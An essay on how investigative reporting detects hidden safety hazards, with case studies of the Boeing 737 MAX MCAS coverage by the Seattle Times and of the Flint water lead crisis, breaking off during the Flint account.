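# Investigative journalism as a detector of safety failures in hazardous industries

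## What it means for a reporter to detect a safety failure

Investigative journalism is reporting that tries to uncover facts that a company, a public body or someone else has kept hidden. The question is whether it can warn of dangers in hazardous industries early enough to prevent harm, and whether it could do the same for dangers at companies developing artificial intelligence.

A hazardous industry is one where a single failure can kill or injure many people, such as aviation, car making, chemicals, nuclear power or drinking water supply. Reporters have exposed hidden dangers in several of these industries. Well-known American examples are the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car that could catch fire when hit from behind; the lead in the tap water of Flint, Michigan; and the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019. In each case, other people knew of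 the danger before any reporter did, and the industry had engineers and officials whose job was to catch such dangers.

### How hazards usually come to light

Most hazards never become news, because a company's own engineers, who are closest to the machine and see the test results first, find and fix them. When this fails, managers may have overruled the engineers, as people usually suspect, but engineers can also convince themselves that a danger is acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. In a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she traced how it happened before the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals (O-rings) in Challenger's booster rockets on earlier flights, and foam had broken off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle on flights before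 Columbia's last. The design specifications allowed neither. Engineers and managers examined the first occurrence, judged it tolerable, and so set a precedent for the next. When a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, they thought they had solved the problem. Later the damage came so regularly that it looked like normal operation.

Vaughan also noticed that worried engineers left a trail of memos before Challenger, whereas before Columbia there were no worried engineers and no such trail. A reporter with good contacts at NASA could in principle have found someone with a warning to pass on in 1985, but there may have been no such person in 2002.

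Government inspectors are supposed to correct for this, since they do not share the company's schedule or habits of thought. But they see much of the plant through records the company keeps, and their agencies depend on politicians for budgets and powers. *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (2019) quotes Charles Perrow, an American sociologist of organizations, who describes Congress as the arm of government that corporations and local interest groups influence most, and says it uses agencies for purposes outside their mandate. Perrow is discussing the Department of Homeland Security, which he calls an extreme case, so the passage makes it plausible that politics can keep inspectors from doing their job but does not show how often this happens.

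Accident investigators have the wreckage, time to study it, and often legal powers to demand documents, but they start work after the harm. Even a good investigation doesn't guarantee that the causes will be fixed. The board that investigated the Columbia accident concluded that NASA had never fixed the organizational causes of the Challenger accident seventeen years earlier. Courts also tend to act late, because a lawsuit over a dangerous product normally needs a plaintiff whom the product has already injured. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its internal papers, but the two sides may settle on terms that keep those papers confidential, including from future customers.

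### The chain from notice to action

Journalism offers a way around these failures through a chain of five steps: someone notices a danger, the information reaches a reporter, the reporter checks it, a news organization publishes it, and an authority or the company itself acts on it.

*Detection* here means bringing a hidden hazard to the attention of people who can act on it, whoever noticed it first. The first to notice is usually an engineer, a resident or a victim. Reporters do not run crash tests or sit in design reviews, and few could interpret the results without help, so the press should not be judged by whether it discovers hazards as a laboratory does. Reporters pass on what others know and substantiate it well enough that people will rely on it.

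Even when an engineer knows of a danger, others may not find out. One reason is what Vaughan terms structural secrecy, in which information fails to pass between the layers of a large organization even though nobody intends to hide it. Another is fear. Todd La Porte, a political scientist at Berkeley who contributed to the same NASA volume, found that the most reliable organizations reward people for reporting errors, including their own. He adds that this is rare in organizations that rely mainly on punishment, which he says include most public bodies and many private ones. An employee there who sees a danger has reason to keep quiet or to take the matter outside. Someone who goes outside and discloses wrongdoing or danger to an authority, a reporter or the public is a *whistleblower*.

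All five steps have to succeed, so the whole process is less likely to work than any single step. If each step worked four times in five, independently of the others, only about a third of hazards (0.8 to the fifth power, or 0.33) would get through all five. The four-in-five figure is made up for illustration, and the steps are surely not independent, since a well-documented leak is easier to check and harder for an official to dismiss. Still, the arithmetic explains why a country can have brave insiders and capable reporters and yet receive few warnings that lead to anything.

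### Detection, amplification and deterrence

Much reporting on safety is *amplification* rather than detection in this sense. It spreads and presses a warning that is already public or known to officials. The test is who knew before the story appeared. A reporter who publishes a technician's discovery of a defect has detected a hazard if the regulator had not heard of it, and has amplified a warning if the regulator had. In less clear cases, such as when a junior inspector knew but the head of the agency did not, the sensible question is whether anyone with the power to act had the information.

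Amplifying a warning that officials already have can save as many lives as detecting a failure they don't know about. An official who has failed to act on a warning for a year may act within a week once voters have read it. But detection requires a source who knows something officials don't, while amplification requires an audience whose opinion officials care about. Counting amplified warnings as detections therefore overstates reporters' ability to find hidden failures.

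*Deterrence* occurs when companies operate more safely because they expect to be exposed, whether or not they are. It is the hardest of these effects to observe, because a company that repairs a valve for fear of press coverage leaves no failure to report. Detecting it therefore requires comparing companies that get more press attention with companies that get less.

Timing needs a measure too. *Lead time* is the interval between a published warning and the harm it warned of:

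lead time = date of the harm − date of publication

The lead time is negative if the harm came first. Prevention requires a positive lead time that is long enough for the authority to act. Suppose an engineer sees a cracked part in January and tells a reporter in June, the story appears in September, and the part fails in December. The lead time is three months. If the regulator takes six months to order repairs, the warning comes too late. If the engineer had told the reporter in January, the extra five months would have given the regulator enough time.

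Some hazards cause harm repeatedly or over a long period, as when one type of aircraft crashes twice or a city drinks contaminated water for months. A news report published partway through has a negative lead time for people already hurt and a positive one for people not yet harmed. Giving a single lead time for such a case is misleading unless we state which harm it is measured from.

Reporting can also fail in two opposite ways. A *false alarm* is a published warning of a hazard that is absent or much smaller than stated, as critics have said of some of the reporting on the Pinto. A *miss* is a serious hazard that no reporter exposed before it did harm. A newspaper that prints every complaint will miss few hazards but will often raise false alarms. Waiting for indisputable proof makes false alarms rare, but more hazards will do harm before the story is published.

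Successful warnings are hard to measure. When a story leads to a repair and no disaster follows, there is no date of harm from which to calculate a lead time, and a sceptic can say there was never any danger. But the absence of a disaster does not make the warning a false alarm. To tell whether the hazard was real, one has to examine the part, the water sample or the test record.

### Disasters that build up unnoticed

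A reporter can detect a safety failure before a disaster only if there are warning signs to find. The British sociologist Barry Turner argued that most disasters have them. His book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) drew on inquiries into accidents and disasters in Britain over eleven years. Its central idea is the *incubation period*, often years long, in which events that contradict accepted beliefs about a hazard accumulate while people overlook or misread them.

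*Barry Turner*, a review of this work, describes how disasters develop. At first, everyone regards the situation as normal, with its customary beliefs about danger and customary precautions. The conditions for a disaster then build up during an incubation period, until an event, which may be quite small, exposes them and the disaster begins. Rescue comes next, and then people revise their old beliefs, with help from public inquiries. On this account, the last error before the disaster is fairly unimportant compared with the conditions that had already built up, which a reporter might discover.

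Turner also classified the reasons people fail to see it. They hold rigid assumptions, fix on a lesser "decoy" problem that obscures the greater one, disregard complaints from outsiders, or lose the relevant facts in a complicated situation. They also let precautions fall out of date, fail to comply with them without anyone noticing, or are reluctant to fear the worst. The disregard of outsiders bears most directly on journalism. Two years before the book, *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) had already compared the public inquiries into three disasters and listed the neglect of outside complaints among the disasters' common causes. One was the 1966 slide of a colliery waste tip onto the Welsh village of Aberfan, a danger local people had complained about beforehand.

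Turner observed that powerful organizations can decide which hazards they will recognize, and that outsiders may see the situation differently and end up in confrontation with them. These outsiders can include the organization's own workers. Tombs (1990) applied the idea to Piper Alpha, the North Sea oil platform that burned in 1988, and argued that workers without managerial authority counted as an outside group, with no legitimate voice on safety. An engineer whose warnings are ignored is in much the same position as a neighbour whose letters go unanswered, and either may eventually call a newspaper.

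Turner's theory draws on official inquiries, which collect testimony and documents on a scale that few scholars could match but exist only because something went wrong. Perrow pointed out that accident investigations examine the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. This is a serious limitation for Turner, whose evidence supports the finding that ignored complaints recur before disasters but cannot be used to estimate how often a complaint foretells one. Plenty of people must have complained about waste tips that never moved. A reporter who gets a call from a worried resident needs to know how often such callers are right.

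Sources also cannot warn a reporter about a danger that no one understands. Perrow's theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984) concerns such dangers. It describes "system accidents", in which several small failures interact in a way that nobody foresaw. Perrow thought these were a minority, however, and attributed the vast majority of disasters to organizational and wider social causes. If he was right, there is something for a reporter to find before most disasters.

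### Outside watchers and reliable organizations

Turner studied failures, but another body of research began with organizations that might have been expected to have disasters and had almost none. In the mid-1980s La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley began studying what they came to call *high-reliability organizations*. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts, one of the founders of this research, names the original three: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. La Porte and Paula Consolini published an influential statement of the findings in 1991, and La Porte developed them in 1996.

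Most of the findings concern practices inside the organization, such as constant training, backup for every vital task, and letting the most skilled person take charge in an emergency regardless of rank. But in the NASA chapter, which draws on both earlier papers, La Porte also writes that an abundance of external "watchers" seems crucial to continuous, highly reliable operation. La Porte's list of watchers includes regulators, congressional committees, industry bodies, professional peers, citizens' groups and former employees, but not journalists.

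La Porte argues that aggressive, knowledgeable outsiders make companies and regulators more likely to accept spending on reliability as legitimate and to bear the cost. Reliability is expensive, and managers under pressure to produce will be tempted to let it decline. The outsiders' role is closer to deterrence than to detection, because they strengthen the resolve of managers who know what they should be doing. Extending the argument from regulators and citizens' groups to the press is reasonable, but the original studies did not test it.

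They were a narrow base in any case. The researchers relied on intensive case studies, and Roberts acknowledges that most work in the field still picks organizations because they seem reliable, or ought to be. Without a comparison group of organizations that lacked outside scrutiny, we cannot tell whether scrutiny produced the good record or merely accompanied it. La Porte warns readers to generalize with care because the three types of organization studied are not a systematic sample. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the conclusions have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. The overview *High reliability organizations* leaves open whether the ideal describes any real organization.

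La Porte's claim about watchers depends on their having full, credible and current information about how the system is performing, however good their access. This is the hardest part for a reporter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission meets the condition by stationing two or three resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, with nearly complete access to the plant's information and review meetings. A reporter has no such right of entry and has to get the information from someone willing to pass it on, or piece it together from outside.

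## How insiders' knowledge reaches a reporter: the Boeing 737 MAX

Engineers told Dominic Gates, the aerospace reporter of the *Seattle Times*, that Boeing had won approval for the 737 MAX with an inaccurate description of software that could push the plane's nose down. Gates needed about four months to prove it. By then one MAX had crashed, and another crashed before his story appeared.

### From the first crash to publication

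On 29 October 2018 a nearly new MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Within about a week Boeing sent airlines a bulletin, and on 7 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, issued an emergency directive. Both told pilots what to do if the tail moved without their command, but neither named the software involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Most pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals with the FAA's consent. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee after an eighteen-month investigation, found that FAA officials had mentioned MCAS in a draft of the directive and then deleted it, supposedly to avoid confusing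 pilots.

Airlines asked for more information, and on 10 November Boeing described MCAS to them. Two days later the *Seattle Times* reported that American pilots had been flying the MAX without knowing about the system. The *Wall Street Journal* ran a similar story the next day. The MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on a software fix, and the company delivered nearly 150 more of the planes before the second crash.

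On 6 March 2019 Gates sent Boeing and the FAA the details of a new story about the safety analysis behind MCAS. He planned to publish it on 17 March. On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. China, Britain and many other countries grounded the aircraft within two days. The FAA waited until 13 March, when Boeing showed officials how closely the movements of the two crashed flights matched, along with a part from the wreckage that indicated the wing flaps were retracted, as they must be for MCAS to operate. Gates's story came out on 17 March, as planned.

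### What was wrong with the safety analysis

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted farther forward, so the nose tended to pitch up in some extreme manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by automatically swivelling the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor on the fuselage showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

The newspaper's articles, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Dominic Gates, Steve Miletich, Mike Baker and Lewis Kamb*, show that the analysis Boeing gave the FAA understated how far MCAS could move the tail. The analysis gave a limit of 0.6 degrees, but the system in service could move the tail 2.5 degrees, out of a physical maximum of just under 5. Boeing had increased the limit during flight tests in 2016, after pilots found handling problems at low speed. It also dropped a requirement that a second measurement,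 the aircraft's vertical acceleration, confirm the manoeuvre before MCAS acted. It did not send the FAA a revised analysis.

Boeing's engineers had also failed to allow for MCAS activating repeatedly. Each time a pilot pulled the nose back up, MCAS reset and could move the tail another 2.5 degrees to push the nose down again, so two uncorrected activations were enough to move the tail to its limit. This cycle occurred more than twenty times on the Lion Air flight.

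A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, because the system read only one of the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. On the Lion Air aircraft, the two readings differed by about 20 degrees even during taxiing, so comparing them would have revealed the fault. Gates pointed out in his first story that Boeing had classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic", and that systems in this class normally need at least two sensors.

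A longer article in June qualified this last criticism. Boeing had used the "hazardous" class only for a failure during a rare banked spiral, which it calculated would happen about once in 223 trillion flight hours. It classed a failure in normal flight as "major", a milder class that allows a single sensor. So the single sensor may have been within the rules as Boeing applied them. The worse mistake was choosing the milder class, which made sense only if MCAS did not keep reactivating and pilots reacted within about three seconds.

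Boeing said the first story contained "significant mischaracterizations" but did not identify any. Its redesign of MCAS is better evidence on whether the hazard was real. Boeing changed the system to compare both sensors, act only once, and move the tail less, as the engineers' criticisms implied it should.

### Why the regulator knew so little

For more than fifty years, American law has let the FAA delegate safety checks to qualified employees of the manufacturer. Before the mid-2000s the FAA appointed these engineers, and they reported to FAA specialists. Under a programme the FAA set up in 2005, Boeing chooses them and they report to Boeing managers. The FAA meant to hand over routine work so that its staff could concentrate on new or critical designs.

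With the MAX, the FAA delegated much more to Boeing, including the analysis of MCAS. Boeing was nine months behind Airbus, and FAA engineers told Gates that their managers pressed them to delegate more and approve the results quickly. The Bend Bulletin's *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing's 737 Max crisis*, a reprint of a July 2019 *New York Times* investigation, similarly describes a regulator that gave Boeing nearly complete control and left some of its key officials unaware of important systems.

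The acting head of the FAA told the Senate that ending delegation altogether would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Several of the system's critics wanted a cheaper change: keep the same Boeing engineers, but have the FAA choose and supervise them again. These critics objected to pressure from Boeing's managers. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39 percent of these engineers said they had experienced "undue pressure". But one of them, Fred Stong, told the newspaper that nobody would have dared to pressure him.

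Delegation also left reporters with fewer people who could warn them. Gates had covered Boeing throughout the MAX's development and knew engineers in the FAA's Seattle office. But many of the FAA staff who had worked on certifying the aircraft first heard of MCAS after the Lion Air crash, so they could not have warned anyone about it before then.

The people who knew about the problem worked at Boeing, and not all of them saw a danger. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this result. In a 2016 email, another employee wrote that a pilot might fight MCAS and end up with the tail far out of position, but doubted that this was otherwise a safety matter. An employee who doesn't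 see a safety problem has no reason to contact a reporter about one. This resembles the normalization that Vaughan described at NASA, although Boeing's engineers explained away a test result and a prediction rather than damage on earlier flights.

### How Gates got the story and checked it

A *beat reporter* covers one industry or place for years and builds sources there. Gates, a former mathematics teacher, had covered aerospace for sixteen years at a newspaper in the region where Boeing builds the 737. He told KNKX (2019), a local radio station, that his expertise came from the people he talked to. According to Talking Biz News, a source told him within days of the Lion Air crash that Boeing was about to warn airlines of a possible instrument failure.

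Gates's FAA sources had only worries and second-hand information at first, he recalled in The Pulitzer Prizes' *'Former Boeing People' and Readers 'Were Universally Angry'*. Then one engineer mentioned that the safety analysis gave MCAS about a quarter of the power that Boeing had announced after the crash. Gates could check this because Boeing's figure was public and the other was in a document, which he insisted on seeing before he published. After several months a source met him in secret and showed him the relevant passage.

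Gates told Roush (2020), in *Pulitzer winner Gates discusses his Boeing coverage*, that most of the material for the first story came from inside the FAA and that Boeing employees contributed more to the later ones. Official channels would not have produced this material. Gates said one of his freedom of information requests to the FAA had taken three years and yielded a completely blacked-out document. His editors also assigned other reporters, only one of whom had covered aviation. These reporters found new sources through LinkedIn and by calling anyone with a connection to the aircraft.

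The document alone would not have made a story, because it was simply the analysis that Boeing had submitted and the FAA had accepted. It contained no objections from worried engineers, as Gates explained to KCBX, a public radio station, so someone had to know that 0.6 degrees was wrong and why it mattered. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight controls engineer, went through the design for the newspaper and was willing to be named. The reporters also had flight data from the preliminary accident report, which showed MCAS acting repeatedly. Each of these sources, along with the testimony of unnamed insiders, could have contradicted the others.

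Gates then sent Boeing every detail he intended to publish and gave the company eleven days to reply. This was fair to Boeing and a good test of the story, but it delayed publication. After the Ethiopian crash, he argued for holding the article back because the second accident might have had a different cause. The team looked into that crash first. On the Thursday, an expert told Gates that the wreckage showed the tail in its full nose-down position, and the editors went ahead with the article.

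A reporter new to the subject would probably have needed longer than four months, and might never have met the engineer who knew about the number. So this kind of work suffers when local newspapers near large plants close. But long familiarity with a company can also make a reporter less critical of it. Gates said he liked the people of Boeing, and the company continued to give him access to its top executives. This doesn't seem to have softened his coverage, but another reporter might have feared losing that access.

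### Why insiders talk, and what it costs them

Engineers who worry about safety normally tell their managers first, but at Boeing this could harm their careers. In 2016 an engineer who represented the FAA inside the company insisted on stricter tests of the fire-suppression system around the MAX's engines. Managers eventually agreed to tougher testing, but Boeing removed him from the programme less than a month after his colleagues backed him. Mike Levenson, who certified repairs, said Boeing fired him in 2013, the day after he reported that he could not approve one.

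The official complaint procedure was not much help. A Boeing manual told such engineers to report pressure from managers to a more senior Boeing manager. The FAA said it had received no whistleblower complaints about pressure to speed up the MAX's certification, which could mean that there was little pressure or that nobody trusted the procedure. Levenson said he had spoken to the agency but had not filed a formal complaint.

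Another engineer, Curtis Ewbank, did use Boeing's internal system. Seven weeks after the second crash, he filed an ethics complaint alleging that managers had rejected a safety upgrade for the MAX three times because of its cost and the pilot training it might require. The upgrade might have detected the false sensor readings, though Ewbank admitted nobody could be certain it would have prevented the crashes. He wrote that he feared retaliation and that co-workers were afraid for their jobs. The *Seattle Times* obtained the complaint, but Ewbank declined to be interviewed. The newspaper also quoted Ray Craig, a former chief pilot on the MAX, who thought well of Ewbank but said that safety had been paramount and the upgrade was not ready to install.

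Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, near Seattle, where Boeing builds the 737, warned his superiors before either crash that the plant was in a dangerous state. He went public only after the crashes. In ICIJ's *It's like a rollercoaster* (2022), he described employees working ridiculous hours and said that on his last day he felt as if he were abandoning the Titanic. An engineer who told the *Seattle Times* about the removal of his colleague hoped that the deaths would force the FAA to take back control of the engineers who act for it.

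*Whistle-Blowing: Myth and Reality* (1996), a review by Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, found that most people who take a complaint outside their organization have already tried inside, and that many whistleblowers suffer no retaliation. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, covers frauds at large American companies. It found that in 82 percent of cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee was fired, quit under duress or ended up with significantly different duties. The findings are compatible, because surveys include many minor complaints that a company can settle quietly, while the fraud study is about scandals. An engineer with evidence against a company's best-selling airliner should expect treatment closer to that in the fraud study.

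This helps explain why Gates's FAA sources insisted on anonymity. If an engineer can lose his job over a signed internal complaint, talking privately to a trusted reporter may be safer. Unfortunately, several of these insiders talked only after people had died, so their warnings came late. This may be partly because reporters were looking for such people by then. But a crash also gives an engineer a stronger reason to take the risk and makes his concerns harder to dismiss.

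### How early the warning was

The story appeared on 17 March 2019, 139 days after the Lion Air crash and seven days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, too late to prevent either. It also did not cause the grounding, which came four days earlier. The FAA received Gates's questions nearly a week before it announced on 12 March that it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft. It changed its mind because of evidence from the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

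The article of 12 November 2018, by contrast, appeared 118 days before the Ethiopian crash. It reported that pilots had been kept unaware of a system that investigators were linking to the first accident. It did not show that the safety analysis was wrong, but it was a public warning, and the FAA let the MAX keep flying.

The FAA also knew more than its public statements suggested. On 17 December 2018 Boeing told the agency that part of the safety analysis still gave the preliminary limit for MCAS instead of the certified design's limit. Somebody at the FAA had therefore already heard the most striking fact in Gates's March story, although the agency's engineers in his article were surprised by it. The story counts as detection for Congress, the public and probably the foreign regulators who had relied on the 0.6-degree figure, but partly as amplification for the FAA.

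By then the FAA had also estimated how many more of the aircraft might crash. Its specialists finished the calculation on 3 December 2018, 97 days before the second crash. They assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft, that Boeing would not fix MCAS, and that one crew in a hundred would fail to respond correctly. On these assumptions, they predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee put that life at 30 years, which works out to one crash every two years, while Good Morning America reported about 45 years.

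Rough arithmetic shows how officials could see this number and still let the aircraft fly. Using the 30-year figure, 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft is about one per 10,000 aircraft-years of service. Fewer than 400 were in service by March 2019, so the chance of a crash before July, when the FAA expected the fix, would have been only 2 or 3 percent. But if 99 crews in 100 cope, there must be a hundred emergencies for each crash, and a fleet of nearly 400 would have an emergency every few months. Safety therefore depended on the crews, and the evidence for relying on them was poor. The day before the Lion Air crash, pilots of the same aircraft had needed the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. In June 2019, three FAA pilots tested a different fault with similar effects in a simulator, and one of them failed to save the aircraft.

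The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2019 that an internal FAA review had found a high risk of another emergency. The figures became public on 11 December 2019, when the House committee released the document, a year after the FAA completed it. The agency told FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, that such estimates were one of several tools it used regularly. Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and that both had acted in line with it. At a hearing that day, the FAA's new administrator, Steve Dickson, admitted that the estimate showed an unacceptable risk.

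If Gates had confirmed his number in January, the FAA would have learned little from his story, and it had already decided to rely on pilots until the fix was ready. For the story to save the second aircraft, others would have had to act on it, such as pilots' unions, airlines, Congress or foreign regulators. Any of them might have demanded better training, but a grounding because of one newspaper article seems unlikely. A leak of the FAA's own forecast in December would have had a better chance of saving the aircraft, since it is much harder for an airline to reassure passengers about a model when the regulator expects 15 such aircraft to crash. A review board in the FAA's Seattle certification office, where Gates had some of his best sources, discussed the forecast on 11 December 2018.

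A story could have prevented the first crash only if it had appeared before anyone outside Boeing had reason to ask about MCAS. A report written in February 2017 by the unions representing the FAA's technical staff could have supported a story about weak oversight. It listed the removal of the fire-suppression engineer and four safety problems on the MAX that managers had let pass. The *Seattle Times* obtained the report two years later. MCAS was not among the four problems, so a story in 2017 might have increased scrutiny of the aircraft without exposing the fault that caused the crash.

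The reporting contributed an explanation of the crashes that went beyond the pilots. In February 2019 FAA officials were still telling the committee's leaders that the Lion Air accident was a "one-off" and blaming much of it on the crew. Gates and his colleagues showed publicly that the regulator had approved the aircraft without understanding it. Gates believes that the coverage, including that of the national newspapers that followed, is one reason the FAA took so long to clear the MAX to fly again. He is not a neutral judge, and two crashes would have led to investigations anyway. The House committee began its own within days of the second crash and eventually collected some 600,000 pages of records, far more than any newspaper could. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that restored the FAA's say in which company engineers act on its behalf, one of the changes the newspaper's sources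 had asked for.

### The door plug of 2024

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day, once again in response to an accident.

In the following weeks, an anonymous commenter on an aviation news site, apparently with access to Boeing's records, wrote that workers at the Renton factory had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without the bolts that hold it in place. On 24 January, Gates reported that a person familiar with the work had confirmed the main point, that Boeing's own staff had reinstalled the plug. On 6 February, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, published its preliminary finding that four bolts were missing. The reporting was accurate and came about two weeks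 before the official account, but it would have been far more useful a month earlier, before the plug blew out.

In December 2019, four years before the blowout, Edward Pierson told Congress about the alarming state of this same factory in 2018 (Pierson, 2019, *Statement of Edward F. Pierson*), and the press covered his testimony. But he described overwork and disorder across the whole plant, and an inspector could not have found the missing bolts from that. The workers who had handled the plug apparently did not know that anything was wrong.

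## Evidence gathered from outside: Flint's water and Firestone's tires

When insiders don't know of a danger or won't talk about it, reporters can look for evidence that the company or agency doesn't control. Residents can bottle their tap water and send it to a university laboratory. Victims file lawsuits and complain to regulators, which creates records that reporters can compare. AI agents also leave public traces that reporters have followed.

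In Flint, a Michigan city of about 100,000 people, residents, scientists and a reporter measured lead in water that the state had called safe. A Houston television station found a pattern of deaths behind lawsuits over Firestone tires. In both cases, outsiders gathered most of the evidence, with help from insiders.

### From residents' complaints to a leaked memo

For more than 45 years Flint bought treated Lake Huron water from Detroit. On 25 April 2014 the city, then under a governor-appointed emergency manager, switched to treated water from the Flint River to save money. Pieper, Martin and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis* how the switch released lead. Detroit's water contained orthophosphate, which helps form a mineral crust inside old pipes that keeps their lead out of the water. The river water was more corrosive, and Flint added no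 orthophosphate to it, so the crust broke down and lead-bearing rust came loose. Michigan's attorney general later estimated that the missing treatment would have cost no more than $200 a day.

Residents noticed almost immediately that something was wrong, but they could not see or taste the lead in their water. In May 2014 a woman told Ron Fonger of the *Flint Journal* that her water was murky and foamy. Others complained of smells and later of rashes, and officials replied each time that the water met the standards. Steve Carmody, who covers Flint for the public broadcaster Michigan Radio, accepted these assurances and still regrets it, according to *How covering the Flint water crisis has changed Michigan Radio* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2016).

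The best early clue to the lead in Flint's water came in October 2014, when the *Flint Journal* reported that General Motors was giving up the city's water because it corroded engine crankshafts. Derrick Jackson, in *Environmental Justice?*, a study of the Flint coverage for Harvard's Shorenstein Center, thinks the next question should have been whether people ought to drink it. Reporters would have found the lead sooner by asking a more technical question, which was what the city was adding to stop the water corroding its pipes. The city was adding nothing, as a resident, LeeAnne Walters, eventually learned from its own reports.

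Walters had asked for a test of her water because her children had rashes and were losing hair. The city found 104 parts per billion (ppb) of lead, about seven times the federal action level of 15. She called the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and reached Miguel Del Toral, a regulations manager in its Chicago office. On 26 February 2015 an EPA official e-mailed the state under the heading "HIGH LEAD", according to correspondence later published on Flint Water Study (2015), the website of a Virginia Tech research team. Del Toral asked what corrosion control Flint was using, and state staff told him that the city had a programme. When Walters told him otherwise he didn't believe it at first, but he asked again and the state admitted that there was no corrosion control treatment.

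Officials also blamed Walters's own plumbing, but Del Toral inspected it and found it was nearly all plastic. He then worked on a more thorough test with Marc Edwards, the Virginia Tech engineer who had helped expose lead in Washington's water a decade earlier. They found lead levels between 217 and 13,200 ppb. Water counts as hazardous waste at 5,000 ppb. Del Toral qualified the highest figure, telling Michigan Radio in The World's *The mom and the EPA ‘rogue employee’ who exposed Flint’s water crisis* that the city had shut off her supply about three weeks earlier, so the water had been standing in an unusually long old pipe. The test showed what such a pipe could release rather than what a family would normally drink. But one of Walters's sons, aged four, already had lead poisoning.

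On 24 June 2015 Del Toral set all this out in a memo to his superiors, with copies to the state. He warned that the lack of treatment was a serious concern for every home with a lead service line (the pipe that joins a house to the water main), and that lead service lines were common throughout Flint. He gave Walters a copy at her request. She passed it to Curt Guyette, an investigative reporter employed by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan to write about emergency management. Guyette published it in July.

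Guyette would have had trouble getting the draft any other way. Del Toral's superiors at the EPA told him to refer reporters to the press office, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Flint Hearing Raises Freedom of Information Concerns* (2016). The agency's regional head, Susan Hedman, told Flint's mayor that the draft should not have left the agency. The ACLU of Michigan later compared it with the final version, which omitted the most important parts, Del Toral's criticisms of the missing corrosion control and of the state's sampling.

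Guyette also sent the memo to Michigan Radio to reach more people. Some journalists there wanted to report it immediately, while others thought the numbers could not be right. A few days later, the station ran a story in which Brad Wurfel, spokesman for the state's Department of Environmental Quality, said that anyone worried about lead could "relax". He went on to call Del Toral a "rogue employee".

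This amplified a warning the regulators already had, since Del Toral said the memo contained no surprises for the state staff he had been arguing with. For residents, it was the first sign that any official suspected a serious lead problem across the city. But the measurements came from a single house, which Wurfel could still dismiss as an exception.

### How the official tests understated the lead

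The state also had test results that supported its position. Federal rules require a city to sample high-risk homes, at least half of them with lead service lines. The city must warn residents and start reducing the lead if more than 10 percent of the samples exceed 15 ppb, which officials usually express as a 90th percentile above 15 ppb. Flint reported that it had passed in both 2014 and the first half of 2015.

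Guyette and Edwards used freedom of information requests to investigate Flint's official water tests. The results, which the ACLU of Michigan published in September 2015, show several ways the tests could miss lead.

The city told residents to run their taps for about four minutes and then leave the water standing for at least six hours before taking a sample. This "pre-flushing" clears out lead that has collected in the pipes. The state's protocol allowed it, but Del Toral considered it a loophole. When Edwards's team retested 20 homes without pre-flushing, the city's method generally gave lower lead readings, and the difference was statistically significant.

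The choice of homes also affected the results. The city sampled 100 homes in 2014 and should have sampled the same ones in 2015. Instead, it collected only 71 samples in 2015, and just 13 came from the original homes. All 13 had tested low in 2014. The city did not return to any home that had exceeded 15 ppb. The owner of the home with the highest result, 37 ppb, said he first heard of it from Edwards. The city also claimed that every home it sampled had a lead service line, but it produced no records to support this.

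On 25 June 2015, five days before the deadline, a state official wrote to the city that the 39 results so far put Flint over the lead limit. He hoped the remaining samples would be below it. Seven of the last 30 or so samples, none above 6 ppb, came from a single stretch of Flushing Road, where the city had replaced the water main in 2007 and had probably replaced lead service lines at the same time.

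Finally, officials removed Walters's result of 104 ppb from the count because her house had a filter, although she said she had disabled it on the city's instructions. One or two homes can decide such a test. With 71 samples, the city would pass if seven exceeded 15 ppb but fail if eight did.

Edwards called this cherry-picking and said it was illegal. The records show that the choices favoured a low result, but not why officials made them. Some may have been rushing to meet a deadline and asked whoever was convenient, since one Flushing Road resident said the person who approached them was a neighbour who worked for the water department. Del Toral would not say that the state had lied to him. For a reporter trying to establish a hazard, the motive mattered less than the flaw, because a flawed test could not show that the water was safe.

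### Three hundred test kits

Criticism of the official tests had not shown how much lead was in the water. In August 2015 Virginia Tech, Walters and other residents, with support from the ACLU, began collecting their own samples. Guyette knocked on doors with the activists. They gave out 300 kits and got 277 back in a little over two weeks, according to CJR's *How an investigative journalist helped prove a city was being poisoned* (2015).

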